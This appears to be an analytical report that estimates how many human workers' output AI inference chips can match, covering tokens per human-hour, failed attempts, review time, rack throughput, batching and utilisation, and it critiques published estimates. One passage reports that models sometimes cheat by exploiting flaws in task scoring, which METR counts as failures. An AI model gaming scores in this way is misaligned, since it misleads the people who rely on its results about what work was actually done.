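Dividing a company's total token use by its staff is a poor way to measure tokens per human-hour. SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens a month per employee, or about 240 million per working day. If a day's work takes 7 to 30 million tokens, the agents would be doing the work of 8 to 34 people for every employee. It seems more likely that a lot of the tokens go to failed attempts or to work that nobody would have paid a person to do, though a few heavy users also account for much of the total. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* reports that at a company that ranked staff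 by token use, employees had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens.

The table compares the estimates. For METR's tasks, it assumes that at least half of the tokens are new.

| Evidence | All tokens per human-hour | New tokens per human-hour | K2.6 by the 2N rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, GPT-5, as Epoch reads them | 100,000 to 1 million | 50,000 to 1 million | 3.2e15 to 6.4e16 FLOP |
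| METR's tasks, GPT-5, successful runs on tasks of one to two hours | 115,000 to 230,000 | 57,000 to 230,000 | 3.7e15 to 1.5e16 FLOP |
| SemiAnalysis' office work, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 80,000 to 350,000 | 5.3e15 to 2.3e16 FLOP |

The totals differ widely, but the counts of new tokens overlap at around 80,000 to 230,000, roughly three to eight times the thinking-speed anchor. The last column assumes K2.6 would need as many tokens as the models in the first column, and leaves out attention. Including attention at 25,000 tokens of context would make K2.6's figures two to four times higher.

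### Charging for failed attempts

These figures mostly describe finished work. An estimate for all the work a model attempts has to add the tokens from the attempts that fail. With a success rate of s and independent attempts, a model needs 1/s attempts on average to finish a task. One of those succeeds and the rest fail, so

**tokens per finished task = T_success + T_failure × (1 − s) ÷ s**

where T_success and T_failure are the average tokens in a successful and a failed attempt. This equals the average over all attempts divided by s, which is the adjustment in the full formula at the start. The mistake to avoid is dividing the tokens of successful attempts by s, because failed attempts often use more.

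In the SWE-bench runs, for example, models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring, retrying and rereading because they can't reliably detect problems they are unable to solve.

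Suppose that K2.6 processes 100,000 new tokens when it succeeds at a one-hour task and 300,000 when it fails.

| Success rate | Successful attempts' tokens ÷ s | True tokens per finished task | FLOP by the 2N rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125,000 | 175,000 | 1.1e16 |
| 50% | 200,000 | 400,000 | 2.6e16 |
| 20% | 500,000 | 1,300,000 | 8.3e16 |

At a success rate of 50%, three quarters of the computation goes into failed attempts, and the shortcut misses half of the total.

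In METR's data, attempts at the same task often aren't independent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest. With only six runs per task, succeeding every time doesn't mean success is certain, since a task on which GPT-5 has a 90% chance would still produce six successes more than half the time. Even so, the results are far from what an even chance on every task would produce.

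Suppose GPT-5 always solves 30 of 90 such tasks, never solves another 30, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 30 on any attempt. Its overall success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts two attempts per finished task. If a user retries each task until it succeeds, up to a limit of five attempts, the easy tasks take 30 attempts, the uncertain ones about 58 and the impossible ones 150. The total is 238 attempts for about 59 finished tasks, or about four per finished task, and about a third of the tasks remain unfinished. A user who knew in advance which tasks were impossible could skip them and would need only about 1.5 attempts for each of the others, so knowing when to give up can matter more than the success rate.

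### Checking the work

Most office work has no automatic tests, so a person has to check each result. Review adds no FLOP, but it uses some of the human time that the model was supposed to replace.

Suppose a person spends v hours checking each attempt at a one-hour task, and T is the average number of tokens per attempt. A finished task takes T/s tokens and v/s hours of review, so it saves 1 − v/s hours. Dividing the tokens by the time saved gives

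**tokens per human-hour saved = T ÷ (s − v)**

In the example with a 50% success rate, T is 200,000. Without review, the model uses 400,000 tokens per human-hour. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt, the figure rises to 600,000. If each review takes half an hour, the model saves no time, however few tokens it uses.

Ten minutes is not a pessimistic figure. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, an online post, argues that human verification costs more than compute on complex tasks. Managers also check the work of human staff, so only the extra review that AI needs should be counted. The simplest way to estimate how many people's work a fleet of chips can do is to leave v out and state the hours of review separately.

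The standard for success also affects s. Models sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. METR looks for such runs and counts the clear cases as failures. If it had counted them as successes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes. In the example with 200,000 tokens per attempt, suppose 50 of 100 runs solve the task and another 10 cheat. Counting those 10 as successes would lower the estimate from 400,000 tokens per finished task to about 333,000, although the model would have done no more useful work.

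Faulty tasks can push the estimate in the other direction, because any tokens a model uses on them make it look less efficient than it is. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model lacked. Leaving them out raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes.

### Whether longer tasks need more tokens per hour

Epoch multiplies its hourly figure by eight to get the figure for a working day. This is right if the day consists of eight separate one-hour tasks. If it is a single eight-hour task, the model may be much more likely to fail, and may also need more tokens for each hour of work.

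The failure effect is easy to calculate under a simple assumption. *Agent Economics*, an online post that builds on Ord's earlier work, treats success like radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task then has a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four. If each attempt uses r tokens per human-hour of task length, then for a task of length L and a model with time horizon h,

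**tokens per finished human-hour = r × 2^(L/h)**

For a model with a two-hour horizon, a one-hour task takes 1.4 times r per hour of work, and an eight-hour task takes 16 times r. An eight-hour day would therefore need about 11 times as many tokens if it were one long task instead of eight one-hour tasks. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* also considers a version in which the risk of failure changes during the task. In that version, the cost of a success rises less steeply with task length, but still faster than the cost of human labour.

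METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the decay model describes the average over many tasks better than any one task. Under the model, GPT-5 would have close to an even chance of success on each attempt at a two-hour task, yet on two thirds of such tasks it either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The formula 2^(L/h) therefore overstates the number of retries needed for tasks GPT-5 can do, and no number of retries is enough for tasks it can't.

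The second effect is harder to measure. Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the amount it may spend per task. On his reading, GPT-5 costs about nine times as much per human-hour on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute tasks. The price per token is the same, so the tokens per human-hour would rise by about the same factor. He called the evidence moderate and thought the cost figures for OpenAI's models might be too high, though that wouldn't affect a comparison between two points on the same model's curve.

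The reanalysis of METR's data disputes his method. A model reaches a two-hour horizon partly by solving tasks of four hours or more, so the spending limit for that horizon has to be high enough to cover those tasks. Dividing the limit by two hours therefore divides the cost of long tasks by the length of a shorter one. Across individual successful runs in the reanalysis, cost per human-hour didn't rise with task length, and even fell.

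The objection to Ord's method seems right, but the figures from successful runs alone are also biased, as the reanalysis acknowledges. A model solves few long tasks, and the ones it does solve probably need unusually little work. The SWE-bench study is useful because it includes failed runs. It also suggests that tokens rise more slowly than human time, but it covers only bug fixes that take people at most a few hours, and its human times are estimates. Up to that length, there is little sign that longer tasks need more new tokens per human-hour in a single attempt.

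### The tasks that nobody can count

This method works only for tasks that a model completes at least some of the time, because if the model never succeeds, s is zero and the formula is undefined. All the figures above therefore come from such tasks, and mostly from ones with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their output as a whole than when a program scores it.

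Other kinds of work may have quite different rates. METR notes that agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It would be a mistake to apply the programmers' 80,000 to 230,000 tokens to an hour of an event planner's time.

The set of finished tasks also changes with each new model, which can make a more efficient model look less efficient. Suppose an old model can do 80 one-hour tasks at 100,000 tokens each. Its successor does the same tasks at 80,000 tokens each and also finishes 20 harder one-hour tasks at 500,000 each. The average rises from 100,000 to 164,000 tokens per human-hour. A fair comparison of two models uses only the tasks that both can finish, as Bai and colleagues did with their 230 problems. An estimate of how much work a fleet can do has to include the harder tasks,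 at their higher token counts.

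## Converting operations into chips and running speed

Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks can perform at most 1e16 operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 uses 6.4e10 FLOP per token, so at that rate one chip could generate about 156,000 tokens a second. In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled the same chip in more detail and got about 5,600 output tokens a second, or 28 times fewer.

A factor of nine comes from the prompts, because Epoch assumed 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens and the chip has to process both. The remaining factor of three comes from attention and from time when the chip can't use its full arithmetic speed. The gap can be much wider with fewer users or longer conversations.

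### Why a chip needs many users at once

Peak FLOP/s is the maximum speed of a chip's arithmetic units, which can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which those numbers arrive. A GB200 rack links 72 chips so that they can run one model together. It has a peak of 7.2e17 FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second, so it can perform 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

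Decoding for a single user takes only four operations per byte of weights read, because a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and requires two operations per token. A rack can perform far more operations than that in the time it takes to read each byte from memory, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators therefore serve many users together. The batch size is the number of users whose tokens the rack processes in the same step. The rack reads each weight once per step and applies it to every token that needs it, so with 500 users, each user accounts for 1/500 of the reading.

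A dense model would need about 310 users for arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights. K2.6 would need nearly 10,000, because each token uses only one weight in 31 but a large batch uses nearly all of them. Very small batches can skip reading some experts, but most batches in Epoch's model are too large for that to matter.

Batching doesn't reduce the reading of keys and values, since each conversation has its own and the rack has to read that whole store for every new token. This is why memory bandwidth usually limits decode even in large batches. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, because the rack processes thousands of tokens from the same prompt in parallel and so does many operations with each weight it reads.

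### Epoch's model of a rack

Epoch assumes that each stage takes as long as its slower part, either the arithmetic or the movement of data. This is a reasonable simplification because a chip can load the weights for the next layer while it computes the current one. For a GB200 rack that serves B users, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
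|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds are spent reading 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, once for each output token. The 0.5 × B term is the time spent reading each user's keys and values 1,000 times.

Servers can overlap the two stages with a technique called chunked prefill. While the memory is busy with decode for one set of requests, the arithmetic units work on the prompts of the next set. Adding up each column then gives the time for a whole batch:

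**time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the data movement takes 919 milliseconds, so the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With about 870 users, each takes 1.3 seconds and the rack generates 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the rack's speed, so adding users slows everyone down without increasing total output.

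The exact crossover is uncertain because Epoch gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 × B in one place and 0.5 × B in another. The lower figure is closer to the result of Epoch's formula and would put the crossover at about 1,090 users.

Longer prompts lower the number of users at which arithmetic takes as long as data movement, because attention makes the arithmetic grow faster than the data movement. Epoch estimates this crossover at 130 users for 25,000 input tokens.

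Speculative decoding also helps when bandwidth is the limit, since the main model can confirm several tokens each time it reads the weights. Epoch estimates that it triples decoding speed at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With everything included, Epoch's uncalibrated estimate for a GB200 rack is 610,000 tokens a second in one passage and 640,000 in another.

### Calibration against real runs

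Real servers also lose time to communication between chips, software overhead and uneven demand for the experts. To account for this, Epoch AI adjusted three numbers in its model so that its predictions came as close as possible to measurements from 111 runs in SemiAnalysis' InferenceX data. The measurements were the delay before the first token and the time per later token. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6.

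In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit and 30% of their peak bandwidth when data movement was the limit, and each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other.

These adjustments reduce the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The cut is close to 35%, which suggests that arithmetic is still the main limit for this kind of request once the batch is large enough. The low bandwidth efficiency mostly increases the batch size needed to reach that point. Applying the 65% and 30% to the simple formula above, without speculative decoding or the fixed delay, moves the crossover from about 870 users to about 4,500. At Epoch's minimum speed of 35 tokens a second per user, 400,000 tokens a second would serve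 about 11,400 users, so a busy operator could run batches large enough to pass the crossover.

The calibration makes the model more believable, but it doesn't directly test the headline figure of 400,000. The uncalibrated model overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. The largest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the headline figure is an extrapolation.

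### From output tokens to workers per chip

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks by the end of 2025. Together they contain 3.4 million chips, which Epoch estimates made up about 40% of the world's AI computing supply, measured in FLOP/s. Epoch also estimates that if all these chips ran K2.6, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

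The table divides these totals by the number of chips, then by 100,000 to 1 million output tokens per human-hour. The last column is for chips that run 24 hours a day and people who work eight, so each chip matches three times as many workers as it would if it ran for only eight hours.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second per chip | Human-hours per chip-hour | Workers per chip |
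|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 21 to 210 | 64 to 640 |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 6 to 64 | 19 to 190 |
| 128,000 | 150 | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 to 16 |

The table counts all 100,000 to 1 million tokens as output, as Epoch did for GPT-5. If half of them were input, every figure in the last two columns would double. The table also assumes that K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5, though it may need more.

The blog post *Compute as People* estimates that an hour on an H100 is equivalent to two hours of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. A chip of the GB200 generation has 2.2 to 2.5 times the bandwidth and arithmetic speed of an H100, so by the same estimate an hour on one would be equivalent to four or five hours of labour, just below the middle row of the table. The comparison is loose because the blog post's estimate is based on prices and running costs.

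### What the model leaves out for agents

The bottom row is too pessimistic for most agent work because Epoch treated each request as a single exchange. In its model, the rack processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch, whereas most of an agent's input is cached.

Caching most of the input makes a large difference. Averaged over the 48,000 racks, Epoch's 500 million tokens a second means a request with 1,000 output tokens takes about 96 milliseconds of a rack's time. If 127,000 of the input tokens are cached and only 1,000 are new, the arithmetic takes about 6 milliseconds on a GB200 rack at Epoch's calibrated efficiencies, assuming the rack's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed. Reading 4.5 gigabytes of keys and values 1,000 times takes about 26 milliseconds at the same efficiencies. The limit is then bandwidth instead of arithmetic, and the request needs roughly a quarter of the rack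 time, before counting the time to read the weights. Speculative decoding would reduce the reading time further.

Memory capacity also limits how many conversations a chip can hold at once. After loading the weights, a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 conversations of 128,000 tokens, or 40 per chip. Agents take up this space even while they wait for a test to finish.

Epoch has since built an index of inference performance around this kind of work. According to a Russian press report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the test load has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens per request. By this measure, a GB300 chip can do the work of eight H200s, the best chips of Nvidia's previous generation, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The index measures potential performance, and when Epoch checked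 it on Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output.

The slowdown from long contexts also varies between models. Epoch AI measured how response times grow with prompt length and found a much weaker quadratic effect in Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus than in OpenAI's GPT models. K2.6's fall from 20 billion to 500 million tokens a second may therefore poorly predict the slowdown in a closed model, even one of similar size.

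### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

An operator can use the same chips to run many copies of a model slowly or a few quickly. Here a copy means one running conversation, not a separate set of weights. Large batches produce more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. Smaller batches spread over more chips run faster because each chip handles less data per step.

Some companies already charge more for faster output. *How batch size affects token cost and speed*, a newsletter post, describes "fast modes" that sometimes cost six times the normal price.

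*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates the trade-off for a leading AI company in 2027. It uses total memory bandwidth instead of FLOP/s, for the same reason that Epoch modeled decoding separately. It assumes a model equivalent to a dense one with 10 trillion parameters, running on a hypothetical chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes a second of bandwidth. One such chip would be roughly comparable to a GB300 rack.

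At the slow end, each chip holds the full model, which is 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, and 11 terabytes of keys and values for 440 copies. It reads all 16 terabytes at every step, which limits it to 45 steps a second. A thousand chips can then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

At the fast end, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. Together they have 7,200 terabytes a second of bandwidth and need to read only 5.3 terabytes per step, so each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second. But at this speed, a thousand chips support only 1,000 copies.

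Dean's forecast for early 2027 falls between these extremes, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on about 4,000 chips. Dean doesn't list the batch size, but the same arithmetic gives this result if each group of four chips serves 300 copies. Each group would read 12.5 terabytes per step with a bandwidth of 2,880 terabytes a second.

| Setting | Copies per 1,000 chips | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second per 1,000 chips |
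|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Forecast for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| Fast end | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

At the forecast's setting, each copy runs five times as fast as at the slow end, while total output falls by only 13%. These speeds are probably too high, because Dean assumes that the chips achieve their full advertised bandwidth. At the 30% that Epoch found for current hardware, the same 300,000 copies would run at about 69 tokens a second.

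Memory is also a problem. Dean's average conversation has 20,000 tokens, and the model has 250 layers with 50,000 numbers in each. Storing all of those numbers for every token would take 250 gigabytes at 8 bits per number, but the forecast allows only 25 gigabytes per copy. Compression could close the gap (K2.6 compresses its own store by a factor of 36), though Dean doesn't mention it. Without compression, each chip would have room for 44 copies instead of 440.

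The fast end of the curves is the most doubtful, because communication between chips takes time regardless of bandwidth. Dean acknowledges that the curves don't fully account for this delay. The 5-millisecond delay in Epoch's calibration would limit a model to 200 steps a second, so it would need to confirm about seven tokens per step to reach 1,350 tokens a second.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a more complete model that includes network speed and delays and searches for the fastest setting at each cost. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the resulting time per token grows with the square root of model size and falls with only the cube root of memory bandwidth, so halving it takes eight times the bandwidth, compared with twice the bandwidth under Dean's simpler arithmetic.

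### What speed adds to a headcount

Running a model faster doesn't increase the number of human-equivalent workers unless the chips also produce more tokens in total. Per thousand chips, Dean's slow setting runs nearly six times as many copies as the forecast's setting but supports almost the same number of workers.

Dividing total tokens by tokens per human-hour already accounts for the speed of each copy. Multiplying the result by 20 because each copy runs at 20 times human speed would count speed twice and make the estimate 20 times too high. The speed multiple is valid only when applied to a number of copies.

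Even then, a copy's speed relative to a person depends on whether we compare thinking or completed work. Dean describes the average copy in 2027 as thinking about 20 times as fast as a person, assuming that people think at about 10 words a second. A copy running at 230 tokens a second generates 828,000 tokens an hour. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, the copy does 0.8 to 8 hours of human work in that time, so it could work slightly slower than a person despite thinking 20 times as fast by Dean's measure.

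Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, avoid this problem by leaving speed out. They estimate how many agents could run at once on chips made from 2025 to 2027. An agent running non-stop works 168 hours a week, so they count it as 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each. With the best current models, they estimate that the agents could work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million employees. This counts only running time, so an agent that takes an hour to do a ten-minute job counts the same as one that does a day's work in an hour.

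Speed shortens projects whose steps depend on each other. Suppose a project takes one person 160 hours and cannot be divided. A copy that finishes eight human-hours of work an hour could complete it in 20 hours, while eight copies at human speed would still need 160 hours, even though both options add the same amount to a headcount. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could run into limits on how far research can be divided and its results recombined.

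Time spent on tool calls also limits the gain from faster text generation. NVIDIA describes an Artificial Analysis benchmark for coding agents in which tool calls take a median of one second. If an agent generates 500 tokens before each call, a turn takes about 15 seconds at 35 tokens a second, 3.2 seconds at 230 and 1.4 seconds at 1,350. The fastest model generates text 39 times as fast as the slowest but finishes only about 11 times as many turns in the same time. Tests that run for several minutes would reduce the difference much further.

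### Why published utilisation figures disagree

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that does useful work, but published figures for "utilisation" or similar terms measure at least four different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 5% to 30% | Share of peak FLOP/s during inference |
| Dean | 10% | Share of peak FLOP/s during inference in 2024, counting input and output tokens |
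| Dean | 30% to 40% | Share of peak FLOP/s assumed for a company's whole compute budget or for training |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 65% | Share of peak FLOP/s while arithmetic is the limit |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 30% | Share of peak memory bandwidth |
| 01.me | 50% | Share of a service's capacity in use, with the rest kept for busy periods |

Epoch AI based its range of 5% to 30% partly on estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Dean checked the 10% figure against a public remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024. The two roughly agree, but the comparison depends on several guesses about growth, reasoning models and prompt length, so it provides little independent support.

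The 50% in 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) belongs in a separate step. Chips that run at 20% of their peak when busy and are idle half the time average 10% of peak over a day. The figures in the table of workers per chip would also need to be halved, since they assume the chips are never idle.

A utilisation figure also has to be based on the same tokens as the calculation. Epoch's results for the GB200 and GB300 racks show how much this matters. The racks had a combined peak of 4.2e22 4-bit operations a second. The table below gives the share of that peak used for K2.6's weights, at 6.4e10 FLOP per token.

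| Input tokens per request | Counting input and output | Counting output only |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 27% | 3% |
| 25,000 | 24% | 0.9% |
| 128,000 | 10% | 0.08% |

The middle column's values fall within Epoch's earlier range of 5% to 30%. But assuming 30% and counting only output tokens would overestimate the racks' output by a factor of ten with 8,000-token prompts and nearly 400 with 128,000-token prompts.

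Utilisation and peak speed must also refer to the same arithmetic precision. Dean lists the B200, the chip in a GB200 rack, at 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a quarter of the 4-bit figure that Epoch uses. The same useful speed is therefore 40% utilisation against the 16-bit peak and 10% against the 4-bit peak.

### When counting FLOP is enough

A FLOP-based estimate is good enough for a rough headcount when the model serves large batches and reads a lot of new text for each token it writes, as it does when summarising fresh documents. The estimate should count both input and output tokens and assume 5% to 30% utilisation. It may still be off by a factor of two or three, but tokens per human-hour are already uncertain by a factor of ten.

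Memory bandwidth needs a separate calculation when conversations are long and mostly cached. For K2.6 in large batches with 25,000 tokens of context, Epoch's calibrated efficiencies imply that reading keys and values takes longer than the arithmetic unless the model processes at least ten fresh tokens for each output token. If speculative decoding is as effective as NVIDIA reports for its K2.6 draft model, this threshold falls to about one. Kimi K3 processed 1.3 fresh tokens per output token in Smékal's coding runs, so either arithmetic or bandwidth could limit a similar agent on K2.6, and it is safest to calculate both times and use the longer one.

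The same applies to copies that have to run fast, because small batches spread the reading of weights over fewer users.

Comparisons between years or generations of chips need to account for bandwidth, even if a FLOP count was adequate for a single year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6×, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6×. Scaling up an old estimate of AI workers by FLOP/s alone would therefore have given a figure 1.8 times too low by the end of the year. The data for a better estimate are available but involve some guesswork. Epoch AI multiplies estimated shipments of each chip by its bandwidth, and has to infer how many of Nvidia's older chips were H200s, which have 76% more memory than H100s.

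## Combining the inputs into a number of workers

Published estimates of the number of AI workers differ by many orders of magnitude. Most are calculated by dividing a supply of computation by the computation needed to match one worker, so their differences can be traced to particular inputs.

### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson's estimate appears in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), a blog post about how fast AI might improve once it matches human experts. He took an outside estimate that GPT-4 needed 3e25 FLOP to train, assumed that training lasted four months, and asked how many copies the same chips could run afterwards:

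- 3e25 FLOP ÷ 4 months = about 3e18 FLOP/s
- 3e18 FLOP/s ÷ 1e12 FLOP per token = 3 million tokens a second
- 3 million tokens a second ÷ 10 tokens a second per task = 300,000 tasks at once

He got the 1e12 FLOP per token from the Chinchilla ratio, which implies 500 billion parameters for a training run of that size. At 10 tokens a second, an hour takes 36,000 tokens, so the estimate amounts to 3.6e16 FLOP per human-hour. That is 19 times the figure for the simplest case for Kimi K2.6.

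Two of these inputs are probably wrong, and their errors shift the count in opposite directions. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but many people believe it has 1.76 trillion parameters and uses about a tenth of them for each token. That would mean 3.5e11 FLOP per token and about 850,000 copies. Davidson also assumed that chips do as much useful arithmetic during inference as during training. If they reach 35% of their peak in training and 12% in inference, the count falls back to about 290,000.

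The figure of 10 tokens a second is partly a definition. Davidson calls an AI "expert-human level" when each forward pass is as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. A model that had to generate ten times as much text to match the expert would not qualify, however good its final answers were. His figure for GPT-4 is therefore a number of simultaneous tasks, and would be a number of workers only for a future model that meets the definition.

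Davidson assumed that each of the next two generations would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before. Training compute then grows a hundredfold and FLOP per token tenfold, so the training chips can run ten times as many copies each generation, which gives 3 million copies of the first successor and 30 million of the second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released later, has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, 17 to 100 times fewer than the 5 trillion that Davidson's assumption implies.

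### A count of systems that don't exist yet

A forum post from November 2024 estimates how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run when it appears. An AGI is a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. Like Davidson, the post takes the supply of computation from the chips that trained the model, in this case over 100 days. It then calculates the computation per worker in four ways, using human speeds from 1.16 tokens a second (typing) to 13.33 (Davidson's figure, taken to be in words).

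The first method assumes a fixed ratio between a model's training compute and its FLOP per token, so the size of the training run doesn't affect the result. The method gives 7,800 to 90,000 AGIs with GPT-3's ratio and 52,000 to 5.9 million with GPT-4's.

This assumption is strange because a fixed ratio of training compute to inference compute per token means that the number of training tokens never grows. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to a dozen open models. Inference takes about 2N per token, so the ratio is 3D. An AGI trained with 2e29 FLOP at GPT-3's ratio would have learned from the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, but would have about 1.1e17 parameters, a hundred thousand times as many as K2.6 has in total. The post itself calls this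 its least appealing method.

The second method assumes that FLOP per token stays flat while training runs grow. It starts from an estimate that ChatGPT generated 9 million tokens a second in 2024, enough for 675,000 workers at Davidson's speed. Scaling that number up with training compute gives 6.1 billion AGIs in 2030. The third method assumes that one AGI needs 1e15 FLOP/s, an estimate for the human brain, and gets 22 million for 2030. The fourth multiplies a forecast of 102 million H100 equivalents by the speed at which each could run a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4. It gives 20 to 225 million, or up to 750 million if future chips use their memory bandwidth better.

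The lowest and highest of these results differ by a factor of about 780,000. Both put human speed at 13.33 tokens a second and use almost the same training run, so the gap comes from FLOP per token, which is 2.2e17 for the lowest result and about 2.7e11 for the highest. Davidson's assumption that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute would give 8e13 FLOP per token and about 21 million AGIs for the same run.

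The post averages all its results across methods and years to get 2.8 billion workers, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest results. The first average is above the "hundreds of millions" at the top of the post's concluding range because a few enormous numbers dominate an ordinary average. A geometric mean would suit numbers this spread out better, though any average would still combine numbers that mostly describe different years.

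Anyone who reuses the post's formulas should correct four slips:

- It restates Davidson's calculation with 2e25 training FLOP over 115 days, which gives 2e18 FLOP/s. The 3e18 that it prints needs his original 3e25.
- It gives training compute as 2 × parameters × tokens. With that formula, Davidson's method would produce only 173,000 copies.
- It prints GPT-4's ratios as 59.7 billion and 597 billion, a hundred times too low, although it calculates the populations from the right values.
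- It puts "capabilities per token" in the wrong place.

Only the last slip is likely to mislead anyone about the result. Capabilities per token is the amount of human thought that one model token replaces, so a value of 0.1 means that the model needs ten tokens for each human one. The post writes:

**population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token)**

The printed formula divides by this term, so a less capable model would supply more workers. The post's tables correctly multiply by it. For example, a value of 0.1 reduces 49.5 million AGIs to 4.95 million in the tables, whereas the printed formula would give 495 million. The post considers values down to 0.00001, but Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 on software tasks imply about 0.03 to 0.3.

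### Epoch AI's seven million

Epoch AI calculated the number of workers for an existing company and model. It estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. An H100 performs at most 1.979e15 8-bit operations a second, according to the specification in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At full speed, all 480,000 would perform 8.2e25 operations a day, so Epoch's figure of 1e25 corresponds to 12% utilisation.

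Dividing 1e25 FLOP a day by GPT-5's 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which is how many the chips could generate. Epoch also estimated how many tokens users asked for. It assumed 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model, which makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch mixed the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

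As a check, Epoch AI pointed out that Google's models processed about 35 trillion tokens a day. Epoch later judged that a newer Google total very likely included input tokens. If the earlier total did too, Google's models were generating far less text than GPT-5, and the agreement between the two figures does little to support the estimate.

The last step divides 19 trillion by the tokens in one person's working day:

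| Anchor | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Finished tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Combined | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million |

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the task range is 7.5 million workers. The combined median is slightly below that, so the thinking-speed anchor did little to raise the median. The anchor may have done more to widen the 90% interval, which runs from 400,000 to 300 million.

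The next table converts all three estimates to FLOP per human-hour. For the chip-speed row, it takes GPT-4 at 3.5e11 FLOP per token.

| Estimate | FLOP per token | Tokens per human-hour | FLOP per human-hour | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 1e12 | 36,000 | 3.6e16 | 300,000 |
| 2024 post, GPT-3's ratio, 2e29 training FLOP | 2.2e17 | 4,200 to 48,000 | 9e20 to 1e22 | 7,800 to 90,000 |
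| 2024 post, GPT-4's ratio, at GPT-4's size | 3.5e11 to 3.5e12 | 4,200 to 48,000 | 1.5e15 to 1.7e17 | 52,000 to 5.9 million |
| 2024 post, flat cost, 2030 | 2.7e11 | 48,000 | 1.3e16 | 6.1 billion |
| 2024 post, brain, 2030 | None | None | 3.6e18 | 22 million |
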